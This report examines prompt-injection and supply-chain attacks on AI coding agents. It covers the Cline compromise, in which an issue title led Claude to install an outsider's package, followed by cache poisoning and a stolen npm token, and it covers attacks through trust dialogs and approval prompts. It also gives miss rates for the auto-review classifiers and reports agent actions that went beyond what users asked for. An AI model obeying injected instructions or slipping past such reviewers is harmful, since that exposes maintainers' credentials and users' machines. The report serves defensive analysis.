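Anthropic and OpenAI can fairly point out that their actions block strangers by default, and that a maintainer has to override this explicitly. Only the maintainer knows what else is on the runner. If a maintainer lets anyone trigger a job that also holds a production cloud key, the vendor may not be able to detect the mistake.

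This defense is much weaker for Anthropic's example workflow. People use agents to sort issues because strangers write so many, which made admitting strangers an expected use of the product. The example turned on the option to admit them, and the documentation described a permission as limited even though it was enough to begin RyotaK's chain. A maintainer could have read the instructions, copied the example and still left the repository open to attack. Anthropic bears most of the responsibility in this case, as Google does for a tool list that its software ignored.

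Anthropic intended Claude Code Security Review only for trusted input, which is a reasonable limit. But Wiz found that the action did not check who had started it, so maintainers had to enforce that limit themselves. Wiz calls such omissions a design choice that shifts responsibility to users who may not understand the risk, and it urges vendors to build in the check. Vendors are better placed than users to do this because one change to an action can protect thousands of workflows.

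The stricter default in Google's April update broke some existing workflows, because unattended runs now ignore a project's settings until the maintainer marks the folder as trusted. *Gemini-CLI Specific GitHub Actions (GHA) Trust Guidance* tells maintainers to decide first whether the workflow handles trusted or untrusted data. They set the same variable in either case, but should secure the workflow first if the data is untrusted. Gemini CLI therefore can't detect whether they secured it. The variable is `GEMINI_TRUST_WORKSPACE` in the advisory and `GEMINI_CLI_TRUST_WORKSPACE` in the guidance, so maintainers should check which name their version uses.

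### Old versions and missing CVE numbers

As with Kiro, a search by CVE number finds only some of these flaws. It finds the Hugging Face flaw, which GitLab's dependency scanner can detect, but misses the flaws that RyotaK and Microsoft found because neither received a CVE number, as trackr.live's *One GitHub Issue, Production Credentials* notes.

The gap matters most to teams that pin their software. Pinning, or keeping a dependency at one exact version, protects a project if someone publishes a malicious update, but it also delays security fixes. GitLab notes that people who used Claude Code's automatic updates had already received the Hugging Face fix. A team pinned to an old version needs to be notified that it should update. Anthropic fixed the GitHub App bypass in January, but RyotaK's article did not appear until June. During those months, a team that relied on CVE numbers had no alert.

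Updating only one component may not be enough. trackr.live recommends at least version 1.0.94 of the action and 2.1.128 of Claude Code, because each contains different fixes. The later Hugging Face flaw raises the minimum for Claude Code to 2.1.163.

There is a reasonable case for not giving every unsafe workflow a CVE number, because a CVE usually identifies a fault in particular versions of a product, while a maintainer's setting can be unsafe in any version. Updating the action does not remove `allowed_non_write_users: "*"` from a workflow copied months earlier. A vendor can still publish an advisory that covers both kinds of problem. Google did this when it listed the fixed versions, told users who had pinned Gemini CLI to upgrade, and asked them to review their workflow settings. The advisory had no CVE number at first, but Corgea's *Gemini CLI* now lists it as CVE-2026-12537.

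## The Cline compromise, link by link, December 2025 to February 2026

Cline, an open-source coding agent, was one of the projects that used the wildcard to let anyone trigger Claude Code's GitHub action. Its maintainers added the workflow on December 21, 2025, so that Claude would post the first reply to each new issue. About eight weeks later, someone published an unauthorized release of Cline's command-line tool on npm.

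An attacker needed a series of weaknesses to get from an issue to a release, because that workflow gave strangers no right to publish one. Several of the weaknesses were in ordinary parts of the build system that are older than coding agents. The security researcher Adnan Khan described the chain in *Clinejection* (2026) before the release happened, and Rizwan confirmed much of it for Cline afterwards in *Post-mortem* (2026).

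### From an issue title to a shell command

Cline wanted the workflow to answer strangers quickly, so limiting it to people with write access would have defeated its purpose. On its own, the wildcard let any GitHub user start a job that read and answered issues, at some cost in model usage. Aikido had warned about this kind of workflow earlier that month, when it published PromptPwnd.

The workflow also copied the issue's title into Claude's prompt, which placed a stranger's words among the maintainers' instructions. This looked harmless because a title is one line long and an agent has to read an issue to sort it. Removing the title would not have been enough, since Claude could still have fetched the issue with its own tools, as Daelman found with similar workflows.

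Claude had much broader access than the job required. It could read, write and edit files, search the web, fetch pages and run any shell command. Because the shell was unrestricted, a successful prompt injection let an outsider run code on the job's runner. A maintainer might have thought such broad access acceptable because the runner was temporary and a damaged file would soon disappear.

Khan tested this part of the chain in a copy of the repository, using his own API key and changing the workflow only to turn on debug logging. His issue title claimed that Claude had to install a helper package before it could use GitHub's command-line tool. Claude Opus 4.5, the model that Cline had chosen, installed the package in every attempt, though Khan does not say how many he made. The package's install script ran immediately, so Claude could not inspect it first.

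The package also appeared to come from Cline. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains that a commit in a fork (someone's own copy of a repository) is available through the original project's address, even after the fork's owner deletes it. The install command therefore named Cline's repository while fetching an outsider's code. A rule that allowed packages only from that address would not have stopped it, and a person reading the command could easily have mistaken the code for Cline's own.

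### Why the restricted token did not help

An attacker who could run code in Cline's triage job, which sorted issues, would have found little to steal there. The job's GitHub token could read the repository and write to issues but not change the code. The only other secret in the job was Cline's Anthropic API key. Someone reviewing this workflow alone might reasonably have concluded that the worst outcome was a large bill for model usage and some strange comments on issues.

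The job could also write to the build cache, where GitHub keeps files from one job for use in later ones. Projects mostly use the cache to avoid downloading the same libraries every time. Each saved entry has a key that later jobs use to retrieve it. Cline's nightly release job made its key from the runner's operating system and a hash, or short fingerprint, of the lock file, which lists the exact version of every library. If the lock file had not changed, the release job could reuse the saved library folder.

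Cache poisoning means saving harmful files under a key that a later job will request. The key in Cline's workflow identified the lock file, not the contents of the saved folder, so a matching key did not show that the files were genuine. Anyone could calculate the key from the public repository. An attacker who saved an entry under it could supply files to the release job without changing Cline's source code. The attacker in the Ultralytics case also tampered with a build cache in December 2024.

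GitHub lets any workflow running on a project's default branch read and write that branch's cache. Cline's triage and nightly release jobs both ran on that branch. Restricting the triage job's token did not stop the job from writing to the cache, because a job can save new cache entries without permission to change the repository.

Willison (2026), in his note on *Clinejection*, writes that both workflows used the same cache key. The attack didn't depend on that. Khan and Rizwan both explain that a workflow can write to the cache even if none of its steps use caching. A maintainer could therefore have searched the triage workflow for caching steps, found none, and wrongly concluded that it was separate from the release.

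The restricted triage token did keep an attacker from simply replacing the nightly job's entries if they were already in the cache. A job cannot overwrite an existing cache entry, and the token lacked the permission needed to delete one.

GitHub's storage limit provided a way around this. When a repository's cache exceeds 10 GB, GitHub deletes the least recently used entries. An attacker can fill the cache with junk until the genuine entries are deleted, then save new ones under the same keys. The rule is meant to control storage, and few maintainers would think to include it in a security review.

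Until November 20, 2025, GitHub removed excess cache entries only once every 24 hours. It then began removing them immediately, which allowed an attacker to empty and refill the cache within a single job. In December, Khan added this method to Cacheract, his public tool for demonstrating cache poisoning. By the time Cline added its triage workflow later that month, these changes had made the technique faster and easier to use.

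### Nightly credentials that could publish a production release

Cline's nightly workflow, which published a preview version at about 2 a.m. UTC, used the cache. It also had access to credentials for npm and two editor extension stores, the Visual Studio Code Marketplace and OpenVSX. The production release workflow did not use the cache, and a maintainer had to approve each run.

The credentials for publishing Cline's nightly (preview) versions could also publish production versions. Both extension stores issue tokens to a publisher, and the same publisher account owned Cline's nightly and production extensions. npm can limit a token to one package, but Cline used the same package name for the nightly and production versions of its command-line tool.

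The approval step protected only the production workflow, so anyone with a nightly token could upload a release directly to the stores or the npm registry. After Khan's disclosure, Cline told him that its approval requirements had helped reduce exposure, but they would not have stopped a direct upload. The Nx attacker had bypassed Nx's release process in much the same way six months earlier.

The extension tokens could have done more damage than the npm token. Cline had recently celebrated five million installs, and many editors update extensions automatically, so a malicious version could have run on developers' machines without their choosing to install it.

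### The unanswered report and the wrong token

Khan reported the flaw on January 1, 2026, through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. He emailed again on January 8 and messaged Cline's chief executive on January 18. He sent another email on February 7 and received only a ticket number in response. He published his findings on February 9, and Cline removed the vulnerable workflow within 30 minutes.

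Cline also started replacing its publishing credentials that day. It replaced those for both extension stores, but on npm someone deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. The team then checked npm's page for managing the organization's tokens, which showed no active tokens because the exposed one did not appear there.

On February 10, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline that still worked. He forwarded the information to Cline. The next day, the company told him it had replaced all its publishing credentials and that the old ones were no longer valid.

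Cline had also checked its releases since December 21, found no unauthorized ones, and concluded that users did not need to do anything. But the audit could show only that nobody had yet published with a stolen credential, and the email had raised the possibility that someone still could. Cline needed to test the exposed npm token. A failed login would have been much better evidence that the token no longer worked than an empty list on a management page.

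Snyk records a second round of credential replacement on February 11. Cline mentioned only the February 9 attempt in its later correction to Khan, so it is unclear whether the second round involved new work or only another assurance. The exposed npm token was still active a week later.

### The release of February 17

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. According to the official advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), the only changed file was `package.json`, which describes an npm package. The intruder had added an install script to put OpenClaw, another open-source AI agent, on the user's machine, and npm still ran such scripts by default. Cline's own program was identical to the one in version 2.2.3.

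StepSecurity, a company that monitors npm releases, flagged the new version 14 minutes after publication. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) explains that the release came from a user account instead of Cline's build pipeline and lacked the usual provenance signature. Cline published a clean version, 2.4.0, at 11:23 a.m. Seven minutes later, it deprecated 2.3.0, which had appeared just over eight hours earlier. It also revoked the correct token.

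As in the Nx case, npm accepted the release without a signature. Cline had already set up trusted publishing, a safer method that does not use a stored token. But Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, inferred from the registry's records that Cline had not turned off publishing with ordinary tokens, so the intruder could still publish that way.

Likhith is also the source of the widely repeated figure of about 4,000 downloads. The Hacker News (2026) credited that number to StepSecurity, but LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) repeated a grith headline that counted each download as a compromised machine. Downloads can outnumber machines because one build server can download a package many times and automated scanners download packages too. Neither Cline's post-mortem nor the advisory gives the number of machines that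 installed the release.

The figure of 4,000 is plausible as a count of downloads. Plate reports 418,545 downloads for the 30 days ending on February 17, an average of about 4,650 every eight hours. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026) quotes the security company Socket's estimate of about 90,000 a week, or nearly 4,300 every eight hours. Microsoft also saw a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day, so at least some of the downloads led to installations.

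Likhith and Plate disagreed about how much danger OpenClaw posed. Likhith warned that it could run a permanent background service with access to files, credentials and a command shell. Plate pointed out that Cline's altered package neither installed nor started that service. Plate's assessment fits the published change better, because the script only installed OpenClaw. Users who did not want OpenClaw still had to remove it, but there is no evidence that the release stole their data.

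The official advisory rates the incident as low severity, which reflects the intruder's choice of a harmless package. That rating is reasonable for someone deciding how to clean up a machine that installed version 2.3.0. But the same install script could have run a program that stole credentials, so the rating should not reassure a project with the same workflow.

### What is known about the intruder's route

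Khan showed that an issue title could make Claude run an outsider's code, but he tested this only in his copy of the repository. In an update quoted by the AI Incident Database, he says he did not overtly test Cline's repository. He worked out the rest of the chain from Cline's workflow files and his earlier research. The same cache technique had worked for him in other projects, but he did not publish a demonstration that took Cline's real credentials.

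Rizwan confirms the wildcard, the unrestricted shell, the shared cache and the failure to revoke the npm token. He also confirms that the intruder used that token to publish version 2.3.0. He explains how an attacker could have used prompt injection and cache poisoning, but he does not identify the issue that started the attack or the job from which the token leaked.

*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) provides the best evidence about the missing part. Bargury searched GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity, and recovered a deleted issue. An account with a name resembling GitHub's own automation had opened it in Cline's repository on January 28, UTC, with a title that contained an injected instruction to install a package. About five minutes later, the account closed the issue and changed the title to "user error".

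Khan had separately noticed unusual failures in Cline's nightly release jobs between January 31 and February 3. The failures matched a known sign of Cacheract, which suggested that someone had poisoned the cache. The anonymous email about working credentials came on February 10, and the unauthorized release followed a week later.

Together, these events make the route Khan described the most likely explanation, but they do not prove every step. No published log shows the npm token leaving the nightly job, and no public evidence connects the GitHub account, the sender of the email and the person who published the release. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* (2026) notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the intruder stole the token. The Hacker News, however, presented the whole chain as fact.

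Cline removed the vulnerable workflow on February 9, so nobody could have used it to obtain the token on February 17. This contradicts a common account, given by Snyk, that an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after Khan disclosed it. If Bargury has identified the right issue, the intrusion began 12 days before the disclosure, and the release used a credential stolen earlier.

The intruder therefore probably did not learn the method from Khan's article, but may have learned it from his testing. His copy of the repository was public, and the test issues had been visible since January 2. The title that Bargury recovered closely resembled theirs. Testing in a private copy, as Daelman had done with Google's workflow, would have avoided that risk. But Cline had received the report before those issues appeared and had nearly four weeks to turn off the workflow before the suspected attack.

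Bargury believes the intruder was looking for bugs, not trying to harm Cline's users. The same account had recently tested a New Relic repository set up for researchers to find flaws in its automation, and OpenClaw is not malware. Plate compares the release to a prank. The harmless package makes this a reasonable inference, but nobody has identified the intruder or established a motive.

### Cline's changes and the cost of breaking each link

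Cline removed its AI triage workflows. Rizwan writes that any future automation of this kind will be read-only and have no shell access. He compares giving a model shell access on a build server while it reads strangers' text to giving every GitHub user shell access to that server.

Cline also stopped using the build cache in workflows that handle publishing credentials, and it now publishes to npm only through trusted publishing. When it replaces a credential, it must test that the old one no longer works or check its fingerprint. By the February 24 post-mortem, the company was preparing a formal process, with response deadlines, for handling security reports. It was also arranging outside audits and reviewing its other automation credentials.

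Keeping the cache out of the release job was probably the most worthwhile of these changes. It adds a few minutes of build time, but it also protects the release from other compromised workflows that can write to the cache. Trusted publishing alone would not be enough. It prevents an attacker from stealing a long-lived npm token and using it days later, but code from a poisoned cache could still run inside the approved pipeline and try to publish from there.

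Removing Claude's shell would have stopped the attack earlier and kept the install script from taking the Anthropic key. It would also have limited what Claude could do with a bug report, but an agent does not need a shell to label issues. Khan recommends allowing only file reading and the GitHub commands needed for the task. Removing both the shell and the cache makes sense because other researchers have found flaws in tool restrictions.

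Restricting who can start the agent is simple but gives up more of the workflow's purpose. *GitInject* (2026) recommends limiting a different Cline-based workflow to a project's members or owners, as a direct fix for instructions planted in the body of an issue. For Cline's triage workflow, the same limit would have required a maintainer to look at a stranger's issue before the agent could help.

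The table includes the failure to revoke the token because revoking it would have stopped the release even after the theft. Cline could have made all of these changes itself except the change to how the cache removes old entries, which only GitHub could make.

| Link | Change that would have broken it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Any GitHub user could start the agent | Limit runs to members or owners | New issues from strangers wait for a maintainer |
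| The issue title went into the prompt of an agent with tools | Have a model without tools read the issue and choose from a fixed list of labels | The agent cannot investigate the issue or write a detailed reply |
| The agent had an unrestricted shell | Allow only file reading and the GitHub commands needed for sorting | The agent cannot run code to reproduce a bug |
| The triage and nightly release jobs shared a cache | Do not restore cached files in jobs with publishing credentials | Each nightly build takes a few minutes longer |
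| Exceeding 10 GB removed genuine cache entries immediately | GitHub separates the caches of jobs that outsiders can start | Jobs reuse fewer files, so some builds take longer |
| Nightly credentials could publish production releases | Use a separate package, publisher account and credentials for nightly versions | Maintainers manage more accounts, and users of nightly versions must switch packages |
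| The stolen npm token still worked after February 9 | Test the exposed token after revoking it, and turn off publishing by token | A short check and a one-time change to the release process |

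## What a trust dialog or an approval covers, 2026

Cline's triage agent ran on a build server, where nobody was present to refuse a command. When an agent runs on a laptop, a user is usually present, and vendors rely on that user at the trust dialog and at each approval prompt. Even if a vendor fixes every flaw that lets project files take effect before the trust dialog, it still has to decide what a user agrees to by accepting the dialog.

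### Four dialogs that one keypress could clear

In May 2026, Rony Utevsky of Adversa AI tested four command-line agents with a repository that defined its own MCP server. All four started the server as soon as the user accepted the trust dialog. Each dialog had yes preselected, so the user only had to press Enter. Adversa named the attack TrustFall.

| Tool | Dialog mentions MCP servers | Dialog lists them by name | Preselected answer |
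|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Trust |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Trust |

The server ran outside any sandbox with the user's full rights, before the model had made any tool calls. The configuration entry could hold the code itself, so the repository didn't need to contain a program file. Gemini CLI's dialog gave the user the most information, but the repository's author chooses the server names, so a malicious server can be called "linter" and look useful.

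Before version 2.1, Claude Code's dialog warned that a project's MCP file could run code, and it let the user trust the folder with MCP servers turned off. Version 2.1 replaced this with a "quick safety check" that asked whether the user had created or trusted the project. The new dialog mentioned that Claude Code could execute files in the folder, but it left out the MCP warning and the option to turn MCP servers off.

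Since September 2025, Claude Code had waited for the user's approval before starting a project's servers. In version 2.1.129, which Utevsky tested, accepting the folder counted as that approval. The repository's own settings could still approve its servers, in which case the user never saw the separate prompt about them.

Unattended runs had no dialog to accept. Anthropic's GitHub action turned on project MCP servers automatically, so a pull request could start a server just by adding an MCP file. In Adversa's test repository, the server sent the runner's environment variables, including a planted secret, to an outside address within seconds. A real attacker would gain most from a workflow with a privileged trigger such as `pull_request_target`. Claude Code's newer default of denying unapproved tool calls would not stop this attack by itself, because the server starts before any tool call.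 Adversa recommends running the agent only on code that someone has reviewed, and blocking any pull request that changes the MCP file until a person has looked at it.

### Whether trusting a folder is consent to what it runs

Anthropic declined the report. It regards the trust dialog as the security boundary for everything in a project's configuration, so it considers a user who accepts the dialog to have consented to the MCP servers too. The flaw that Check Point found in 2025 crossed that boundary because the servers started before the user had answered. On this view, servers that start after the user accepts are working as designed.

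There is a good case for this position. A trusted project can run code through its hooks, build scripts and tests, so blocking its MCP servers gains a user little if they then ask the agent to run the tests. The VS Code team member Tyriar made a similar argument about automatic tasks. Asking about each mechanism separately would also add to the prompts that people already accept by reflex.

Adversa accepts where Anthropic drew the trust boundary but objects that users aren't told enough before they cross it. Permission to execute files "here" suggests that access is limited to the project folder, but an MCP server can read SSH keys, cloud credentials and other projects on the same machine. Adversa also considers the warnings inconsistent. If a project tried to turn on bypass mode, Claude Code showed a second warning in red with "No, exit" preselected. It showed no such warning when a project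 approved its own MCP servers, although those servers could run code without any decision by the model. Anthropic replied that the two settings work on different surfaces, and that an extra defense on one doesn't mean the other lacks a boundary.

Adversa has the better argument about the wording. Anthropic's position depends on treating acceptance as consent, but people can't consent to something the dialog doesn't mention. The old dialog fit both the warning and an option for people who wanted help reading unfamiliar code without starting its programs. Anthropic's position is stronger against Adversa's further proposal to require separate approval for every new server, because that would add more prompts. Its position is weakest on a build server, where the maintainer who set up the workflow may have trusted the project but could not have agreed to a file that a stranger added later.

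After finding the same behavior in all four tools, Adversa decided this was a shared convention that no single vendor could fix, so it did not seek replies from the other three vendors through the usual private reports. Anthropic did not respond when Help Net Security asked for comment.

### Settings that a project cannot override

An organization can decide which project MCP servers may run before any developer sees the trust dialog. Claude Code's managed settings override any settings in a repository, and an administrator can push them from Anthropic's admin console or install them on each machine. Utevsky recommends using them to turn off automatic approval of project MCP servers and to list the few that may run. An individual developer can also install the managed settings file.

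An empty list is safer than a list of approved names, since a repository can put any command under a permitted name. Managed allow rules offer less protection, because the project's own allow rules still apply unless a managed deny rule blocks them.

Adversa says few organizations do this. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* quotes the company's technology chief, Alex Polyakov, who said he had not often seen secure managed configurations and had "seen the opposite". He blamed the difficulty of understanding the settings, especially for people who build software mainly by prompting. The setting names add to the difficulty, since `enableAllProjectMcpServers` looks like a convenience but gives permission to run a stranger's programs. The two ways of delivering managed settings also can't be combined, and each has its own compatibility limits.

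Polyakov's remark is an impression from a security company's work, not a count. Managed settings are clearly practical for large deployments, since Anthropic reports that Garner Health used them to set auto mode as the permission mode for all 550 employees. A company may therefore use managed settings without blocking project MCP servers.

### What people approve

After a developer trusts a folder, the approval prompt is supposed to let them block individual dangerous commands, but Anthropic's paid testers approved most of them. Two later surveys asked developers about their everyday habits.

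*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files and 36% for connecting to the internet or outside tools. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still approved some actions this way, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

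Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey can't show that awareness makes people careless, but it gives little reason to expect warnings and training alone to help much. Developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line lists of changes) were more careful about several risky kinds of action, perhaps because a diff gives them something concrete to check.

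Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Nearly half said they read requests carefully, while a third skimmed them and a fifth approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. If those answers are accurate, developers focus on requests that seem risky or unexpected. That is sensible when most prompts are harmless, but it gives attackers a reason to make dangerous commands look routine.

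Anthropic's usage data also suggest that people can still say no. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented but only 3% of permission requests. The comparison is imperfect because users may reject a plan over taste.

Many people avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had tried bypass mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about a Bash command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff had allowed every command beginning with `python`. One person's rule let Codex start another copy of itself with its protections turned off.

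A reusable approval turns one decision into permission for commands nobody has read. According to *From Approval to Abuse* (2026), text in an untrusted repository can also influence how broad a permission the agent requests. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools not treat repeated approvals as a settled preference, because the user may just be tired. A saved approval can also expose a password if the approved command contained one.

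### When the prompt leaves out what matters

Reading an approval prompt carefully doesn't help if the prompt misrepresents the action. Adversa AI's *SymJack* (2026) describes an attack on six agents in which the user approved what looked like an ordinary file copy. The destination was a link to the agent's own configuration, so the copy changed which programs would start in the next session.

Google and OpenAI declined the report because they considered the behavior intended, since the user had explicitly approved the command. Cursor closed it as a duplicate, and xAI and GitHub had not replied when Adversa published. Anthropic also rejected the report, but Claude Code later began showing a file's real destination in the prompt. For some sensitive files outside the project, though, version 2.1.129 showed the location only in the text of a secondary option, where a user who pressed Enter could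 easily miss it.

In July, Wiz's *GhostApproval* reported the same kind of problem in an overlapping group of six assistants. In several of them, the agent identified the dangerous target in its reasoning, but the confirmation prompt did not show it. Hyrax (2026) lists fixes in version 1.69.0 of Amazon Q Developer's language server, in Cursor 3.0 and in Antigravity. Augment and Windsurf had acknowledged the report but not released patches by the time Wiz published. Windsurf wrote the file before its accept and reject buttons appeared, so rejecting the change could only undo a write that had already happened.

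Google and OpenAI's defense is unconvincing here because a user who approves copying a video hasn't agreed to rewrite a configuration file. It is more convincing when the prompt is accurate but the command leads to something else.

In June, Mozilla's Zero Day Investigative Network (0DIN) demonstrated that harder case. In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) asked Claude Code to get a newly cloned project running. The project failed with an ordinary-looking error that named a setup command, and Claude ran it. The command started a script that fetched text from an internet record the attacker controlled and executed it, which gave the attacker a shell on the developer's machine. The command was the one it appeared to be, but its name didn't indicate that it would lead to running text fetched from the internet.

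The repository contained a script that ran whatever a remote server supplied, which a careful reviewer should have questioned, so Hall and Engelbrecht's statement that it contained no malicious code is true only in a narrow sense. They recommend that agents show users any script a command starts and anything that script downloads. Showing the script would help, but showing the download is less dependable because the attacker can change the record between the check and the run, and few people will read several files before a routine installation. A sandbox is more useful here because it limits what the command can do, no matter what text the server sends.

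### Letting a model decide

If people approve nearly everything and sometimes can't see what they are approving, a vendor can ask them less often and let a model make the routine decisions. Anthropic introduced auto mode on March 24, 2026, and Willison (2026) wrote about it that day in *Auto mode for Claude Code*. OpenAI followed in April with Auto-review for Codex. Both companies argue that constant prompts reduce security, because tired users approve blindly or turn the checks off. Both also want agents to work for hours without stopping, so safety was not their only motive.

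According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit ordinary project files without review, and it still follows narrow allow rules. Most other actions go to a two-stage classifier. The fast first stage errs on the side of blocking, and the slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first flagged. After a block, Claude can look for a safer approach. If it is blocked three times in a row, or 20 times in a session, Claude Code asks the user to step in or, if the run is unattended, ends it.

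Codex runs commands freely inside its sandbox. With Auto-review, a separate model reviews requests to go outside it. In OpenAI's illustration of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review, and each of those would have interrupted the user under manual approval. The reviewer denied seven. Codex found another way to proceed in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

The companies disagree about what the reviewer should see. Anthropic's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. An injected instruction in a web page therefore never reaches the classifier, and the agent's explanations can't influence its decision. However, the classifier may lack context, such as where a file name or job number came from. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the company's reviewer normally sees tool output as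 well. This gives the reviewer more evidence, but also exposes it to text that an attacker may have written.

| Test | Dangerous actions the reviewer allowed |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, 52 real actions that exceeded the user's request | 17% |
| Claude Code, 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Claude Code, 1,053 plainly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Claude Code, synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |
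| Codex, synthetic actions that exceeded the user's request | 9.7% |
| Codex, synthetic injections that ran code or sent data out | 0.7% |
| Codex, the same test with deletion and tampering included | 9.8% |

These figures come from different tests, so they don't rank the two products. The 17% is about nine missed actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, it could treat a request to clean up a pull request as permission to overwrite the project's history. OpenAI says that most of the extra misses in its broader test were actions the reviewer rated as not serious enough to block, and that the researchers often agreed.

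False alarms were rare. Anthropic's classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample from its employees, and Auto-review denied 0.9% of requests that OpenAI staff had approved. The OpenAI figure is a false-alarm rate only if the staff were right to approve those requests, which is in doubt.

Auto mode's perfect score in the injection test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs is weak evidence that its classifier stops attacks. Even in bypass mode, which has no classifier, only 0.09% of attacks against the Claude models succeeded on average, so the classifier had few attacks left to stop. The test is more informative about Codex, where Auto-review cut the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI released a newer version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

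Neither company presents its automated reviewer as a guarantee. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead Auto-review, and Anthropic says auto mode should not replace careful human review of important infrastructure. In July 2026 the AI Now Institute showed that a hostile repository could get Claude Code in auto mode and Codex with Auto-review to run its code. The institute doesn't recommend going back to approval prompts, because it expects tired human reviewers to miss the same attacks.

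Auto mode is probably an improvement for someone who would otherwise use bypass mode or approve everything. Someone who reads each command carefully may lose protection, as Anthropic acknowledges. Anthropic compared real sessions that had been flagged for safety review and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The comparison also doesn't show how many people are in each group.

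### What would show whether prompts protect people

The best evidence would come from experiments that record what people notice and refuse. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) is a useful model, although its 113 participants were not software developers. Each supervised the same simulated day of 18 actions by an AI assistant, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. One group reviewed every action, another reviewed only the requests that a model forwarded to them, and a third wrote standing rules in advance.

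People who had to approve each action in Yan's study blocked about 60% of the excessive ones, far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. But Yan's prompts explained each action in plain language, the session was short, and the actions were much easier to judge than shell commands. The two results don't show which of these differences mattered.

Standing rules did about 20 percentage points worse than individual approval. Participants chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions went back to the prompt, where they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they saw. Some of those approvals may have been reasonable. All 31 people in the rules group who were asked about calling the airport to confirm a flight agreed, and many travelers would welcome that call. Yan also added people to the rules group after the original random assignment, which weakens the comparison.

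A similar study of coding agents should follow developers in their own repositories for weeks, with harmless substitutes for the dangerous commands. It should compare prompts that show the raw command with prompts that explain its effects. It should also count refusals of safe commands, since someone who refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Afterwards, researchers should ask the developers what they thought they had approved.

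None of these studies measured how people respond to trust dialogs. To address the dispute over TrustFall, researchers could run a smaller experiment. They could give developers an unfamiliar project with a harmless MCP server, show half of them Claude Code's old dialog and half the new one, and count how many in each group let the server start.

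## How common weak settings are in public repositories, April to November 2026

When a developer saves an approval, it becomes a line in a settings file, and many developers publish those files with their code. Researchers can therefore count weak settings directly instead of asking people about their habits. Of the several teams that did this in 2026, some counted permissions and others found passwords in the same files.

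### Weak settings in 2,660 agent setups

Kapner and colleagues, of Ben-Gurion University and the software company Red Hat, published the most detailed count of permissions in September. They looked for repositories that advertise or distribute agent configuration, using GitHub's topic labels, README files that mention configuration files, 30 curated lists and several plugin marketplaces. They found 9,295 candidates. They discarded 3,065 in which their scanner found no agent configuration, 1,633 that had only instruction files, and 1,322 with too little else to study. After they removed duplicates and failed scans, 3,171 remained.

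Of these, 2,660 were setups, which combine at least two kinds of component, such as hooks and MCP servers. The other 511 were collections of skills. A skill is a reusable set of instructions for one kind of task, sometimes with scripts. This selection favors elaborate configurations whose owners wanted other people to find them, so the percentages don't describe GitHub projects in general.

The team found at least one of three weaknesses in 409 setups, or 15.4%. Some setups had more than one.

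| Weakness | Setups | Share of all setups | Share of setups with the relevant component |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP server package with no fixed version | 260 | 9.8% | 24.5% of the 1,063 with MCP configuration |
| Skill that approves a broad set of tools in advance | 101 | 3.8% | 5.1% of the 1,988 with skills |
| Allow rule for any command, or for a program that can run other code | 67 | 2.5% | 12.6% of the 533 with hooks or settings |

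An unpinned MCP server usually starts through `npx`, npm's tool for fetching and running a package. If the configuration names the package but not its version, the harness can later run different code from what a developer checked, even if the configuration hasn't changed. This does harm only if someone publishes a malicious version in the meantime. Specifying an exact version pins the package, but that package may still load newer versions of its own libraries unless a lock file pins those too.

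At least in Claude Code, the skill setting is less risky than a saved allow rule because its approval lasts only until the user's next message. Deny and ask rules still apply.

The 2.5% for broad allow rules seems low compared with an earlier count. In January, the security company UpGuard (2026) examined 18,470 public copies of `.claude/settings.local.json`, the local file where Claude Code saves approvals for a project. It found that 14.5% let Claude run any Python script and 21.3% allowed any use of `curl`, a program that downloads and uploads data. Only 1.1% contained a deny rule.

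The two results are compatible because UpGuard looked only at files that exist to record permissions, while most of the setups in the Red Hat study had no hooks or settings files. UpGuard's figure is more relevant to how often Claude Code users write broad rules. It also fits better with Anthropic's data on how many users have written such rules.

### What a line in a settings file means

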